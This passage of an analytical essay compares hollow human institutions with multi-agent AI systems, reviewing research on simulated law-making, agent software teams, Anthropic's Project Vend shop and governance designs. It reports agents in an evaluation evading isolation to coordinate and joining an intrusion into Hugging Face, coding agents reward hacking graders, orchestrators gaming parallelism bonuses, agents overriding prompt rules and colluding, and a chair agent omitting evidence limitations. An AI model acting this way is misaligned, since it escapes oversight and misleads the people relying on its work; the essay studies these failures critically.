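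When Rehm let a single agent enact laws without a vote in the harshest version, only 15 per cent of groups survived intact. When he kept the vote but let the models reason at greater length, survival rose to 27.5 per cent, and the agents passed nearly three times as many laws. Giving the group a treasury of 100 fish also raised survival to 27.5 per cent, mostly without expulsions. If five agents keep the lake full, its supply falls short of their needs by at most seven fish a round, so the treasury could have covered the shortage for the whole game. But the agents had to pass a law to distribute the fish, and most groups still failed.

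### What the voters saw

Rehm also tested whether the way the software presented a law affected the vote. He made several versions of one law from an earlier game. One version expelled an agent immediately, and the summary of its effects named that agent. Another expelled an agent only in a later round, so the software had no immediate expulsion to report. Some voters saw a one-sentence description of the law, while others saw its full code. Voters approved the immediate expulsion 8.3 per cent of the time and the delayed one 54.7 per cent of the time.

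| What voters saw | Approved immediate expulsion | Approved delayed expulsion |
|---|---|---|
| One-sentence description | 12.3% | 74.3% |
| Full code | 4.2% | 35.4% |

The voters mostly understood what they were approving. When explaining their votes on a delayed expulsion, they mentioned the expulsion two-thirds of the time if they had seen the short description and 80 per cent of the time if they had seen the full code.

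Rehm concludes that the form of a choice matters more than the agents' ethical beliefs. The gap between immediate and delayed expulsion is not good evidence for this, because the two laws do different things. A person, too, might accept a rule for a future emergency but refuse to throw a colleague out today. The comparison between the description and the code is stronger evidence, because the same delayed law lost half its support when voters saw the code.

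Adding one sentence to the prompt had an even larger effect. In the harshest version of the fishery, agents accepted their own expulsion 34 per cent of the time. With the same law and the same state of the lake, this rose to 91 per cent when Rehm added a sentence about their duty to the community, and fell to 2.5 per cent when he added one about self-interest. So if agents in the Claude town had voted against more proposals, that would not have proved they were judging the laws on their merits, because a different prompt could have produced the same votes.

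## Job titles, managers and reviewers in teams of agents

The agents in the simulated towns and fisheries could make their own laws. A human designer usually organises the agents that do practical work, often by copying the structure of a company. One agent becomes the engineer, another the tester and sometimes a third the chief executive. Some critics doubt that agents in such subordinate roles form a society, but a team can be useful even if it isn't one. A team is also easier to judge than a town, because the program it writes either runs or crashes.

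### Two software companies

Two systems from 2023 set the pattern for giving agents job titles. *MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated software company with five roles. When a user asks for a program, the product manager writes a requirements document, the architect turns it into a list of files and interfaces, the project manager divides the work into tasks, the engineer writes the code, and the quality-assurance engineer writes tests. The agents post documents to a shared pool instead of chatting, and each role follows only the documents it needs. Hong and colleagues wanted to prevent idle talk and keep information from getting distorted as it passed from agent to agent.

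*ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a software company of AI agents that work together through conversation. The company moves through design, coding and testing, each split into smaller jobs for two agents at a time. One agent gives instructions and the other proposes solutions until they agree or reach ten rounds. Only the agreed solution passes to the next phase. The second agent can also ask for details before answering, such as the exact name of a software library, which makes it less likely to invent one.

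Each paper reports that its own system beats the other. Hong and colleagues rated how well the programs ran from 1 to 4, and gave MetaGPT 3.75 and ChatDev 2.25. Qian and colleagues found that 88 per cent of ChatDev's programs ran, compared with 41 per cent of MetaGPT's. In their tests, MetaGPT's overall quality score (0.152) was barely higher than that of GPT-Engineer (0.142), a single agent. GPT-Engineer took a tenth of the time and used a quarter of the tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. The two papers used different tasks and measures, so their results don't show which system is better. Their ablations are more informative because each compares a system with a reduced version of itself.

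### Removing the roles

Hong and colleagues started with an engineer working alone and added colleagues.

| Team | How well the program ran (1–4) | Manual corrections needed | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer alone | 1.0 | 10 | 83 |
| With product manager | 2.0 | 6.5 | 112 |
| With product manager and architect | 2.5 | 4.0 | 143 |
| With product manager and project manager | 2.0 | 3.5 | 205 |
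| With all three | 4.0 | 2.5 | 191 |

The full team did far better than the lone engineer and cost only about 50% more, but these are averages over just two tasks. Each added role also added a step and a document, whereas the lone engineer started coding without written requirements or a design. A fairer comparison would use one agent that had to write the requirements, the design and the task list before coding. If it did as well as the full team, the improvement would be due to the documents rather than the division into jobs.

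Qian and colleagues kept ChatDev's phases but deleted the role descriptions from every agent's prompt. The share of programs that ran fell from 88 to 58 per cent, and the overall quality score fell from 0.395 to 0.221, the largest drop in their ablation. But the descriptions contained more than job titles. A programmer agent told to prefer graphical interfaces built them, and without that instruction it wrote command-line programs. A reviewer agent described as careful about bugs was more likely to find some. The ablation therefore shows that instructions matter, but it doesn't isolate the effect of job titles.

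Qian and colleagues also stopped the process after each phase. The quality score was 0.251 after the first draft, 0.369 after the agents filled in unfinished code, 0.372 after code review and 0.395 after testing. Review took up more of the agents' conversation than any other phase after design, yet it raised the score by less than 0.003. More programs ran after review, but more also contained placeholders for missing code. Review may have had benefits that the score does not measure. The score combines whether a program runs, whether it has placeholders and how closely its text resembles the request, so a calculator that adds incorrectly could still score well.

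The first versions of MetaGPT had a similar weakness in review, because agents that only read the code overlooked errors. A later version let the engineer agent run the code, write tests for it and try up to three times to fix what failed. This raised success on two standard sets of short programming problems by 4.2 and 5.4 percentage points. On larger tasks, manual corrections fell from 2.25 to 0.83 per program, while the agents used about a quarter more tokens.

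### What a title can change

An agent's title may change its instructions, as it did for ChatDev's programmer. It may also determine which information and tools the agent gets. In MetaGPT, the product manager can search the web, the engineer can run code, and the architect reads the requirements but can ignore the test reports. A title that changes none of these may affect only the agent's tone.

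ChatDev's chief executive seems close to this last case. *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* (2025) reproduces its prompt, which describes the agent as an "active decision-maker on users' demands and other key policy issues" and mentions speaking to the organisation's management and employees. That description doesn't explain how to design a program. *Think-on-Process* (2024) lists seven ChatDev roles and notes that the chief executive works out the design with the chief technology officer. Two agents may improve a design by discussing it, but they might do so equally well with any other job titles.

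The title of chief executive has also spread. *CodeAgent* (2024) describes a team that reviews code changes, and its chief executive has nearly the same duties in policy, strategy and leadership. The prompt adds that this agent specialises in summarising complex code reviews, which is the only part connected with the team's work. This looks like the copying under uncertainty that DiMaggio and Powell described, although reusing a prompt that has worked elsewhere also takes a programmer almost no effort.

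Researchers could isolate the effect of a job title by changing only the title and keeping the instructions, documents and tools the same. For example, they could call ChatDev's reviewer "chief executive" in some runs and "agent four" in others. If the programs came out equally good, the title would have made no difference to their quality. The ChatDev ablation cannot isolate this effect because it removed titles and instructions together.

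### How teams fail

Cemri and colleagues (2025) built a widely used taxonomy of these failures, called MAST. Human readers went through records of agent teams at work and sorted the failures into fourteen kinds. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.88, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers then checked a language model's labels against the human ones so that they could use the model to label many more records.

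The fourteen kinds of failure fall into three groups: flaws in the system's design, agents working at cross purposes, and inadequate checking. Design flaws made up a little over 40 per cent of the failures and inadequate checking a little over 20 per cent. The second figure may understate how much checking matters, because a good final check could also have caught mistakes that began elsewhere.

Some of these teams had a verifier that checked only superficial properties. In one case, ChatDev wrote a chess program, and the verifier checked that the code compiled but not that the game followed the rules of chess. Like the fire inspector who signed the certificate in his car, the verifier gave its approval after checking little of what the user cared about.

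*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar failure in a team whose agents estimated probabilities one after another. The later agents settled on a confident figure without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. In another team, agents criticised one another's estimates, and pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view. These are single cases, so they show how checking and criticism can go wrong but not how often.

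*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) covers far more cases, 3,211 failed runs. It attributes the failures less to an agent's initial mistake than to the team's inability to repair it, verify the work or reach agreement. The moderator or hierarchy failed in 42.9 per cent of the runs, but we can't conclude from this that moderators do harm, because the sample contains no successful runs, where they might fail just as often. The study also found that contributions of little value were more than three times as common in teams of seven agents, which is at least a warning against adding members for their own sake.

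Organising agents into a team creates new ways to fail. In a framework called AgentVerse, a model first "recruits" a set number of agents by describing them in a fixed format. *MASLab* (2025) examined an unusually bad case with a fairly small model. On two of three tests, more than half of the failures happened because a response was in the wrong format, so the team never gave an answer. A stronger model would probably make fewer of these errors.

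*Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (2026) points out that MetaGPT divides the work before running any code. By the time the engineer can discover which bugs a file contains or which functions should share code, it is too late to change the plan. Andrews and colleagues made much the same complaint about governments that adopt a complete reform plan before they know what the problem is.

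### A chief executive for the shopkeeper

Anthropic, which develops Claude, worked with Andon Labs, which evaluates AI safety, to test an agent in a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. At first, a single agent nicknamed Claudius ran it and lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss.

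Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, when Claudius got newer models, better tools and a manager, another agent called Seymour Cash with the title of chief executive. Cash set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and ended one message with "Execute with discipline. Build the empire." It also announced that all financial decisions needed its approval.

After Cash arrived as manager, discounts fell by about 80 per cent and Claudius gave away half as many items. Cash refused more than a hundred requests from Claudius to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many. Store credits doubled and refunds, which give up the whole price rather than part of it, tripled. Anyone who looked only at the discounts would therefore have thought Cash far stricter than it was. Anthropic suggests that the shop may have started to make money in spite of Cash.

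An approval rate of nearly 90 per cent does not prove rubber-stamping, because Claudius may have stopped sending requests that it expected Cash to refuse. The same problem applies to the Claude town's votes. The rise in refunds is better evidence of weak supervision, as is Cash's response when an employee proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Cash called the idea brilliant and suggested terms for 400 pounds. It cancelled the plan after another employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans such contracts.

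Cash, the manager, and Claudius, the shopkeeper, ran on the same model, and Anthropic says they shared many blind spots. A human manager might know something that the shopkeeper doesn't, but Cash usually had no such advantage and sometimes made things worse. Anthropic's staff occasionally woke to find that the two agents had spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence".

Procedures helped more. When a customer asked for a new product, Claudius now had to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before replying. It quoted higher prices and longer delivery times as a result, but both were more realistic. The inventory system always showed what each item had cost, and Claudius could collect payment before placing an order. Anthropic compares such checklists to an institution's memory of past mistakes.

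Another new agent, Clothius, designed and ordered T-shirts, hats and stress balls with its own set of tools, and many of these products made a profit. Anthropic attributes this success partly to the clear separation of roles, which let Claudius concentrate on food and drink.

The experiment cannot show how much each change contributed. Anthropic adjusted the shop continually, the newer models would probably have done better without any new colleagues, and employees had begun to tire of asking for discounts. To test the manager, Anthropic could have sent a random half of Claudius's requests to Cash and applied a written rule to the rest, such as never selling below cost. A rule that worked as well as Cash would have been cheaper and would have avoided Cash's all-night conversations.

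### One agent or several

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, task and structure. It used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and kept the prompts and tools the same. In one kind of team, the agents worked separately and the software joined their answers. In another, they debated as peers. In a third, a coordinator divided the work and checked the results.

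The table gives the single agent's success rate and each team's change relative to it. On financial analysis, for example, the coordinator raised success from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent, a relative gain of 80.8 per cent.

| Task | Single agent | Team with a coordinator | Team of peers | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +74.5% | +57% |
| Research on the web | 31.8% | +0.2% | +9.2% | −35% |
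| Office tasks | 62.9% | −1.2% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Fixing faults in software | 52.2% | −3.1% | −5.4% | −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −41.5% | −70.0% |

On a sixth test, of command-line work, separate agents did about as well as one agent, but a team with a coordinator did 19.2 per cent worse. A hybrid team had a coordinator but also let the agents talk to one another. On financial analysis it did slightly worse than a team with only a coordinator, and on planning it did 39.1 per cent worse than one agent.

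The type of task explains much of the difference. When agents analyse a company, one can read the news, another can read the official filings and a third can study the effects on operations, and the coordinator can combine their findings. In Minecraft, an agent building a wall looks up the recipe, moves the stone into place and then crafts the wall. The coordinated team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and only the third agent did any necessary work. Kim and colleagues rate the two tasks as almost equally complex, so the required order of steps seems to matter more than difficulty.

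Teams with a coordinator beat teams of peers by only 2.2 percentage points on financial analysis and 1.2 on software repair. The peers did better on the other three tasks in the table, by 2.8 to 5 points. Much of the gain on financial analysis must therefore have come from dividing the work or exchanging findings, which a team can do without anyone in charge.

Kim and colleagues also argue that coordinators limit the spread of errors. By their estimate, errors grew 17.2-fold among separate agents and 4.4-fold with a coordinator. These figures come from an analysis of the tokens in the agents' records, not a count of wrong answers. Measured by failed tasks, teams' error rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's. The separate agents were also a weak baseline, because the software joined their answers without comparing them or taking a vote.

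The teams also had the advantage of more computation. Kim and colleagues describe the computing budgets as equal, but they matched only the maximum number of steps. The teams used between 1.6 and 6.2 times as many tokens as the single agent, and those with a coordinator used nearly four times as many. Some of the gain on financial analysis may come from that extra computation. The losses on planning are more striking because the teams did worse despite using more tokens.

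Kim and colleagues found that extra agents tend to do harm once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. On the office tasks, however, peers helped even though the single agent already succeeded 63 per cent of the time. If the pattern holds, teams will become less useful for any given task as models improve, and the models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

The study's formula for choosing a structure picked the best of the five arrangements 87 per cent of the time when tested on new combinations from the same six tests. It was much less accurate at predicting how well a team would do. A simple version, based on the model's general ability and the number of tools and agents, accounted for 36.0 per cent of the variation in results. Adding all the measures of coordination raised that only to 37.3 per cent. The study gives designers a reason to try a single agent first,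 but they would still have to test the team on their own work.

### Which parts earned their place

The evidence is strongest for the tester's role. *TraceDev* (2026) reports what happened when researchers removed one agent at a time from a team that turns written requirements into code. Without the tester, the success rate fell to 13.9 per cent, the lowest of any version. The programs were almost as long as before (409 lines compared with 416), so anyone judging the team by how much code it wrote would hardly have noticed that the tester was gone. The result comes from one model on one set of tasks, but it agrees with what happened when MetaGPT's engineer began to run its own code.

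MetaGPT's result also suggests that a team can test its program without a separate tester. The engineer improved by running tests itself, whereas removing TraceDev's tester also removed the cycle of testing and repair. Here the company template contributed the rule that somebody must run the program before it goes to the customer. ChatDev's chess program shows that running the program is not enough, because the check has to cover what the customer wants.

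Dividing labour helped when agents could gather different information at the same time or, in Clothius's case, had different tools and products. A single agent was better for work that had to happen in a fixed order. Written requirements and designs probably help too, but these tests haven't shown that different agents need to write them.

The case for managers is the weakest. Cash added little to the shop, and coordinators did no better overall than peers. The useful changes mostly gave an agent information it lacked, such as an error message from a failed test or the price the shop had paid for an item. Cash mainly gave Claudius the opinion of another copy of the same model. A manager with separate information might do better, for example if it saw the shop's bank balance and past losses while the shopkeeper saw only the customers' requests. Even then, the designer should check whether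 showing the shopkeeper those figures would work just as well.

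## Where the agent cases resemble the human ones and where they differ

Seymour Cash, the agent that served as chief executive of Anthropic's shop, added little to the business. An audit law that a ministry passes to please a donor may achieve just as little, but the motive is different, because people gave Cash its title and it did not adopt the title to impress anyone. The table compares the human and agent cases.

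| Case | Who copied | Why | Whom the copy could mislead | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government reforms | Ministries, on donors' advice | Money and legitimacy | Donors and evaluators | Rewards for results |
| Company law | Legislatures, colonial governments and, in Japan in 1950, an occupying power | The authority of foreign codes, or compulsion | Reformers who compared statutes | Familiarity with the law, or people with a reason to sue |
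| Warrant chiefs | Colonial officials | Cheap control | The officials themselves | Villagers who accepted one man's orders and could remove him |
| Cargo cults | The members | Disputed: goods, equality or self-rule | Some believers | Knowledge of how the goods were made |
| Moltbook | The site's builders | Probably because Reddit was familiar | Journalists and researchers | A reason to reply, and votes that filtered out harmful posts |
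| Simulated law-making | Researchers, though the agents often wrote the laws | To study how agents govern | Researchers and, in the case of Lux, the agents | In various cases, execution, a stake in the result or independent voters |
| Agent teams | Programmers | A familiar way to divide work | Designers and customers | Information that the other agents did not have |

### Who supplied the template

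In isomorphic mimicry, an organisation benefits from the form it copies, whereas the people who receive a transplanted institution may have had no say in it. Most of the agent institutions are transplants. Emergence AI built the town hall, Moltbook's operators told agents to upvote, and ChatDev's designers created its chief executive.

The warrant chief is the closest human parallel. But the British imposed their chiefs on villages that already governed themselves, whereas agents in a new simulation have no earlier government to lose.

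It makes sense to ask what officials in a hollow ministry gain from pretending that it works, but when an agents' town hall achieves nothing, it is better to start with the designer's choices.

Agents supply some of the template themselves. The Claude agents wrote their own constitutional articles, and not necessarily to gain legitimacy or money. A model trained on many constitutions tends to write another in the same style if it has a tool for amending one. None of the human cases has quite this cause, since even Colombia's legislators had a foreign authority to cite.

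Agents can also organise themselves in ways that nobody asked for. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a team of agents that turned mathematics into proofs a computer can check. The orchestrator, the agent in charge of the others, gave each sub-agent a separate set of files and alternated between review and repair. The researchers had supplied the orchestrator and sub-agents but had not suggested either practice. The model's training data probably included a good deal about project management. Still, separate files had an obvious use, because two agents that edit the same file produce conflicts that take a lot of work to reconcile.

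*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) describes a more alarming example. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents in a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI found an unauthorised way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant them to work in isolation. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, divided up tasks and developed shared conventions. About 700 joined an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Someone who read only the evaluation's official design would not have known that the agents had organised themselves this way.

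### Rewards for looking organised

Development economists argue that hollow ministries persist because they are rewarded for looking functional. Moltbook's agents earn nothing by taking part, and Cash had no salary to protect. If agents have a comparable reason to look organised, it probably comes from their training or from the people who build them.

In reinforcement learning, developers score a model's attempts and adjust the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), describes a failure called pseudo-parallelism, in which an orchestrator that gets a bonus for running sub-agents in parallel starts some that do no useful work. This is much like a donor paying for an audit committee that never audits anything. Sub-agents are also easy to count. *SwarmBench* (2026) defines a system's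 parallelism as its number of sub-agents, but calls the result swarm behaviour only if the task benefits from being divided.

Developers can withdraw such a bonus before training ends. The survey gives the reward for the orchestrator of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, as

*r* = *r*<sub>perf</sub> + λ₁*r*<sub>parallel</sub> + λ₂*r*<sub>finish</sub>

The first term rewards success at the task, and the others are bonuses for how the orchestrator organises the work. The developers report that they reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so that by the end only success was rewarded. A donor could similarly pay for an audit committee to exist in its first year, and afterwards pay only for what it uncovers.

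Teams of agents can also select for the appearance of success. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) studies coding agents that learned to raise their scores from automated graders without doing the task as intended. Orchestrators could come to favour these agents when assigning work, and a step that combined several agents' submissions could keep the hacked ones. However, these agents were faking results rather than institutions.

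Many developers also have people compare answers, then train the model to give answers like the ones those people preferred. People might well prefer an answer that mentions three rounds of review, so a model could learn to mention reviews whether or not they improved anything. This is plausible, but the studies of Moltbook, the simulated towns and the agent teams did not test it.

A company that builds agents might sell more software by advertising a "reviewer" agent that catches nothing, which would be isomorphic mimicry. But Ruan (2026), in *Governance by Design*, finds that dozens of independent teams have built wallets, payment systems and marketplaces for agents, while he found none that offered a constitution, a court or continuous monitoring of agents' values. He thinks this is because such things bring in no immediate revenue. If so, the market tends to leave institutions out, whereas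 donors pay for imitations of them.

A capability trap also depends on people who would lose something if the pretence ended, but a programmer can delete a manager agent without putting anyone out of work. Agents are easy to rerun, and Törnberg proposes giving matched groups of them different rules while keeping the models and tasks the same. If someone looks for them, hollow agent institutions should therefore be easier to find and remove than hollow ministries.

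This advantage may shrink as a system grows. Ruan reports that Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026, so changes to the site now affect a large company's investment. He wants designers to build institutions early, and cites ICANN, which coordinates internet names and began in 1998, when the internet had about 150 million users. But if institutions built early last longer, any mistakes in their design will also last longer.

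### What the copies lacked

Enforcement was a problem in several human cases, such as the attendance scheme for nurses in Rajasthan. Software can sometimes solve it outright, as it did in Rehm's fishery. Rules that exist only in a prompt are weaker. *Institutional AI* (2026) notes that they carry no penalty, so an agent may override them when they conflict with its objective. People often keep rules out of moral commitment, emotion or concern for their reputation, but its framework for agents relies only on explicit mechanisms that others can verify. Ruan cites an experiment in which runtime enforcement suppressed collusion between agents after prohibitions in their prompts had failed.

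Memory matters more for agents than for people. In *Escaping the Anthropomorphic Trap*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) imagine a software team of AI agents that receives a vague request. The product manager turns it into a detailed specification for something nobody wanted, the developer builds it perfectly, and the tester confirms that it matches the specification. In a human company, somebody would probably remember an earlier decision and object. Wang and colleagues call the agent team a phantom bureaucracy because it copies a firm's hierarchy without the shared memory that makes it work.

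Wang and colleagues would store more of the memory of past decisions in the code itself. For example, a temporary fix would carry a mark that fades once the fault it addresses is gone, so that a later agent knows it can delete the fix. The argument rests on imagined scenarios, and an ordinary file of past decisions might serve much of the same purpose. Wang and colleagues accept that human job titles help people understand a team and hold somebody accountable for it.

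Sometimes agents do not have the problem an institution was made to solve. Wang and colleagues argue that programmers divide software into small parts largely because people can hold only a few things in mind at once. A model can take in far more text, so dividing the work may only hide useful information from each agent. This fits the tests in which a single agent beat a team at planning in Minecraft, but not those in which teams did better at financial analysis. But dividing software also makes it easier to check and limits the damage from a mistake, and agents need both benefits too.

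### Borrowing from courts and journals

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that societies rely less on individual virtue than on lasting institutions such as courtrooms, markets and bureaucracies, and that large populations of agents will need digital equivalents. They say a courtroom works because the roles of judge, attorney and jury are well defined, no matter who fills them.

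The office of warrant chief was well defined too, and it failed partly because of the people it was meant to govern. Who fills the roles can also matter, since a judge and jury that are copies of one model may share blind spots. Evans and colleagues partly allow for this, since they want AI systems with different values to check one another. For instance, a labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring algorithm.

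Törnberg draws on human institutions more cautiously, treating their principles as hypotheses. Academic journals relied on the effort of writing a paper to limit submissions, and on reviewers who felt some obligation to their profession and had partly independent expertise. Agents can write papers much faster, feel no such obligation and may all make the same errors. He proposes that the people or organisations running agents earn credits for adequate reviews and spend them to submit papers. Because this could encourage superficial reviews, he suggests that other reviewers check them. Törnberg has a stake in the idea, since he runs MoltJournal, a journal for research agents that applies five of his seven principles. He presents the journal as an illustration and reports no results from it.

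### Sixteen institutions and a score

Ruan's prescription is much more detailed. He takes it from Talcott Parsons, a twentieth-century American sociologist who held that every viable society must secure resources, pursue collective goals, coordinate its members and preserve its values. Each function has its own group of institutions, and each group is divided by the same four functions, which gives sixteen institutions. A legislature, for example, belongs to the political group and combines people's competing demands.

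Ruan then asked four yes-or-no questions about each institution in the OpenClaw ecosystem, which includes Moltbook, a market for add-ons and many related projects.

| Question | Institutions that passed, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Does it have dedicated infrastructure? | 9 |
| Does it have working mechanisms? | 3 |
| Does it coordinate with other institutions? | 0 |
| Do written values or principles guide it? | 0 |

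The total is 12 points out of 64, or 19 per cent. Stricter and more generous scoring gives 17 and 30 per cent.

The score mostly measures form. To earn a point, a mechanism needs a published specification or dedicated infrastructure, evidence that somebody has used it and a purpose specific to governance. Evidence of use is better than a charter alone, but the honest fire inspector could have provided it too, even though the report went into a drawer. The add-on market gets credit for scanning add-ons for viruses, whether or not people install fewer malicious ones as a result. Two researchers independently scored the ecosystem and agreed well (Cohen's kappa was 0.82), but their agreement doesn't show that the mechanisms helped anyone.

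The scoring is also inconsistent in places. Ruan calls the 19 per cent "potential rather than operative" capacity, although each point requires documented use. He writes that the legislature scored nothing, but his results give it a point for MoltDAO, a voting project at the hackathon stage. Elsewhere he says that projects at that stage count as absent. Without that point, the total would be 11.

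An ecosystem could score highly but still work badly, as Uganda's anti-corruption laws did. The Igbo women's meetings would have scored poorly because they had no published specification. Ruan acknowledges that his criteria favour formal mechanisms and may miss informal coordination. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) uses the same sixteen categories to check that a proposed set of governing agents is complete. A designer could pass that check by assigning an agent to every category, even if none of the agents had yet governed anything.

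The list is more useful for noticing what is missing. Ruan found that the ecosystem could hide suspect add-ons automatically but gave their publishers no way to appeal, which is a gap whatever the total score. He also warns that a partial set of institutions may be worse than none, for example if agents can lose their membership but have no court to hear their case. He says his claim that all sixteen are necessary would be weaker if, for example, an ecosystem with fewer than eight of them stayed cooperative and aligned with human aims.

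### One task under three institutions

Gurney and Morstatter (2026), in *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, question whether the list of institutions should come from human societies. They regard markets, auctions and firms as one region in a much larger space of possible institutions. A human service contract usually assumes that one lasting provider has the skill, controls the work, owes the duty and receives the payment. An agent's skill can be copied in a moment without its bank balance or debts, so these roles need not belong to the same provider. History offers many institutions to study, but all of them were made for human participants.

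To compare institutions, Gurney and Morstatter separate the rules from the agents that live under them:

*B* = Run(*L*, *C*, Π, ξ)

*L* is the institution, including its positions, rights, duties and procedures. *C* is what the agents and their surroundings are capable of, Π is the agents' objectives, beliefs and ways of deciding, and ξ is outside events. Together they produce the behaviour, *B*. A coherent set of rules can be impossible to carry out with the available capacities, or it can be feasible but work badly for a particular population. This is partly why rule through chiefs had different results among the Yoruba and the Urhobo.

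Gurney and Morstatter also simulated sixteen route-planning agents, each with an exact copy. Eight customers posted 64 tasks and set aside payment in advance, and there was only enough computing power for four tasks at a time. The researchers ran the same tasks under three institutions.

| Institution | Status of the copy | Who owes the work | Who gets paid | Economic participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
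| Ordinary market | A new, independent supplier | The supplier that takes the task | That supplier | 40 |
| Licensing | A skill that the original agent owns | A temporary worker with no account | The original agent | 24 |
| Succession | A successor that inherits the original's commitments but not its balance | The original and its successor jointly | Whichever does the work | 40 |

The agents planned the same routes and finished every task at the same time under all three institutions. Someone reading a log of their technical actions could not tell which institution was in force, even though the institution determines who is richer at the end.

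Who owes the work matters most when something goes wrong. In the ordinary market, a customer whose copy fails to deliver has a claim only against that copy, whereas under succession the original should still owe the work. Every task in the simulation succeeded, so this difference never mattered. Japan's duty of loyalty was similarly hard to assess while nobody invoked it. Gurney and Morstatter say that their simulation shows these institutions can run, not that they are efficient or give agents good incentives. They also allow that a careful search for institutions might keep leading back to familiar human forms, which would suggest that those forms do more than accommodate human limitations.

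### Agents with no aims of their own

Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* that no group of agents is yet a society in the full sense. Their definition requires individual objectives, shared rules, autonomy, and a large population whose members interact over time. An agent's objective may come from its user, and thousands of agents may each have the objective of maximising their own profit, but each agent must be able to pursue its objective even against the interests of other agents or of the system as a whole.

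A software team with a planner, an executor and a reviewer fails this test because its members exist only to produce the program. Moltbook has the scale, but Lee and colleagues find only limited evidence there of autonomy or individual objectives, because outsiders can't see how much owners steer their agents. The agents in Rehm's fishery could starve, which gave each of them an interest that conflicted with the others', but five agents are too few to meet the scale requirement.

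The point about objectives may be useful even to someone who rejects this definition of a society. Agents on a coding team that share one goal have no conflicting interests for a court or a vote to settle, but agents that shop or negotiate for rival owners do. A court or a vote might help them.

Lee and colleagues also discuss trading programs that follow fixed strategies on a stock exchange. They consider this a society of the firms that run the programs, not of the programs. Much of Moltbook may have been a society of owners in the same way, since the people who set their agents to mint tokens were competing for something they themselves wanted.

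## Tests that tell a working institution from an imitation

An owner whose agent votes, trades or settles disputes with other people's agents needs to know whether the institution the agent is using works. The human cases suggest eight tests. Two need only records of what the agents did. The other six are experiments, few of which would be possible in a ministry or a village.

### Reading the records

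The study of construction permits compared the legal waiting time with how long firms actually waited. Researchers can make the same comparison among agents by finding every occasion when a rule applied and counting how often the agents followed it. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, did something similar with a simulated parliamentary inquiry. An agent acting as committee chair received evidence from two opposing witnesses, each of whom made a claim and stated two limitations, such as a small sample. A real chair has a duty to report the evidence with its limits. Depending on the model, the simulated chair left out both limitations for between 20 and 65 per cent of the claims it cited.

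Some gaps between rule and conduct do no harm, and the Indonesian headman's way of sharing rice may have improved on the rule. Perfect compliance can also mislead, because software may have produced it. In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) told simulated buyers not to bid more than a good was worth to them, and the software lowered any bid that broke this rule. Someone who read only the corrected bids would conclude that every buyer had obeyed.

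A researcher can also count how often agents use a power, such as a reviewer's right to overrule. Such counts can mislead, as Japan's duty of loyalty shows, because a rule that nobody invokes may be dead, dormant or so effective that nobody tests it. Xie and colleagues also simulated how an academic conference chooses papers. An area chair agent read the reviews and recommended a decision, and a programme chair agent made the final decision after seeing the same paper and reviews. In one set of 944 cases, the programme chair followed the recommendation 933 times. The programme chair may have been rubber-stamping, but the two chairs apparently ran on the same model and could easily have reached the same decision separately. Giving the programme chair some deliberately bad recommendations would help to show which explanation is right.

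The number of times an institution is used is more informative when compared with the number of occasions to use it. Han (2026), in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, ran a pilot study of auditing in which language-model agents had a reason to make false reports but made none in 2,400 decisions. An auditor who caught nobody would have missed nothing, but the agents were equally honest under every condition, so the pilot offers no evidence that auditing made them honest.

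### Planting bad proposals

The researchers in Delhi gave licence holders an independent driving test, so they knew which drivers the licensing office should have failed. With agents, an experimenter can mix bad proposals with good ones and see whether the agents approve the good ones and reject the bad ones.

Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this with simulated company boards in *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*. They had a language model write sound business proposals and similar ones with a fatal flaw, such as sums that did not add up or a breach of regulations. All the boards ran on GPT-4o, an older model, but the members of each board were told to take a particular attitude to AI.

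| Board's attitude to AI | Sound proposals approved | Flawed proposals approved |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 97.5% | 86.5% |
| Neutral | 100% | 77.0% |
| None stated | 97.5% | 51.4% |
| Sceptical | 97.5% | 14.9% |

An observer who saw only the sound proposals could not have told the most careful board from the most careless. Similarly, the 98 per cent approval rate in the Claude town doesn't show how carefully proposals were reviewed, because even a board as strict as the sceptical one would have approved nearly all of them if they were all sound.

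The sceptical board does not seem to have rejected proposals simply because they would have handed decisions to AI agents. It approved flawed proposals of this kind only 3.5 percentage points less often than other flawed proposals. The neutral board approved them 36.4 points more often.

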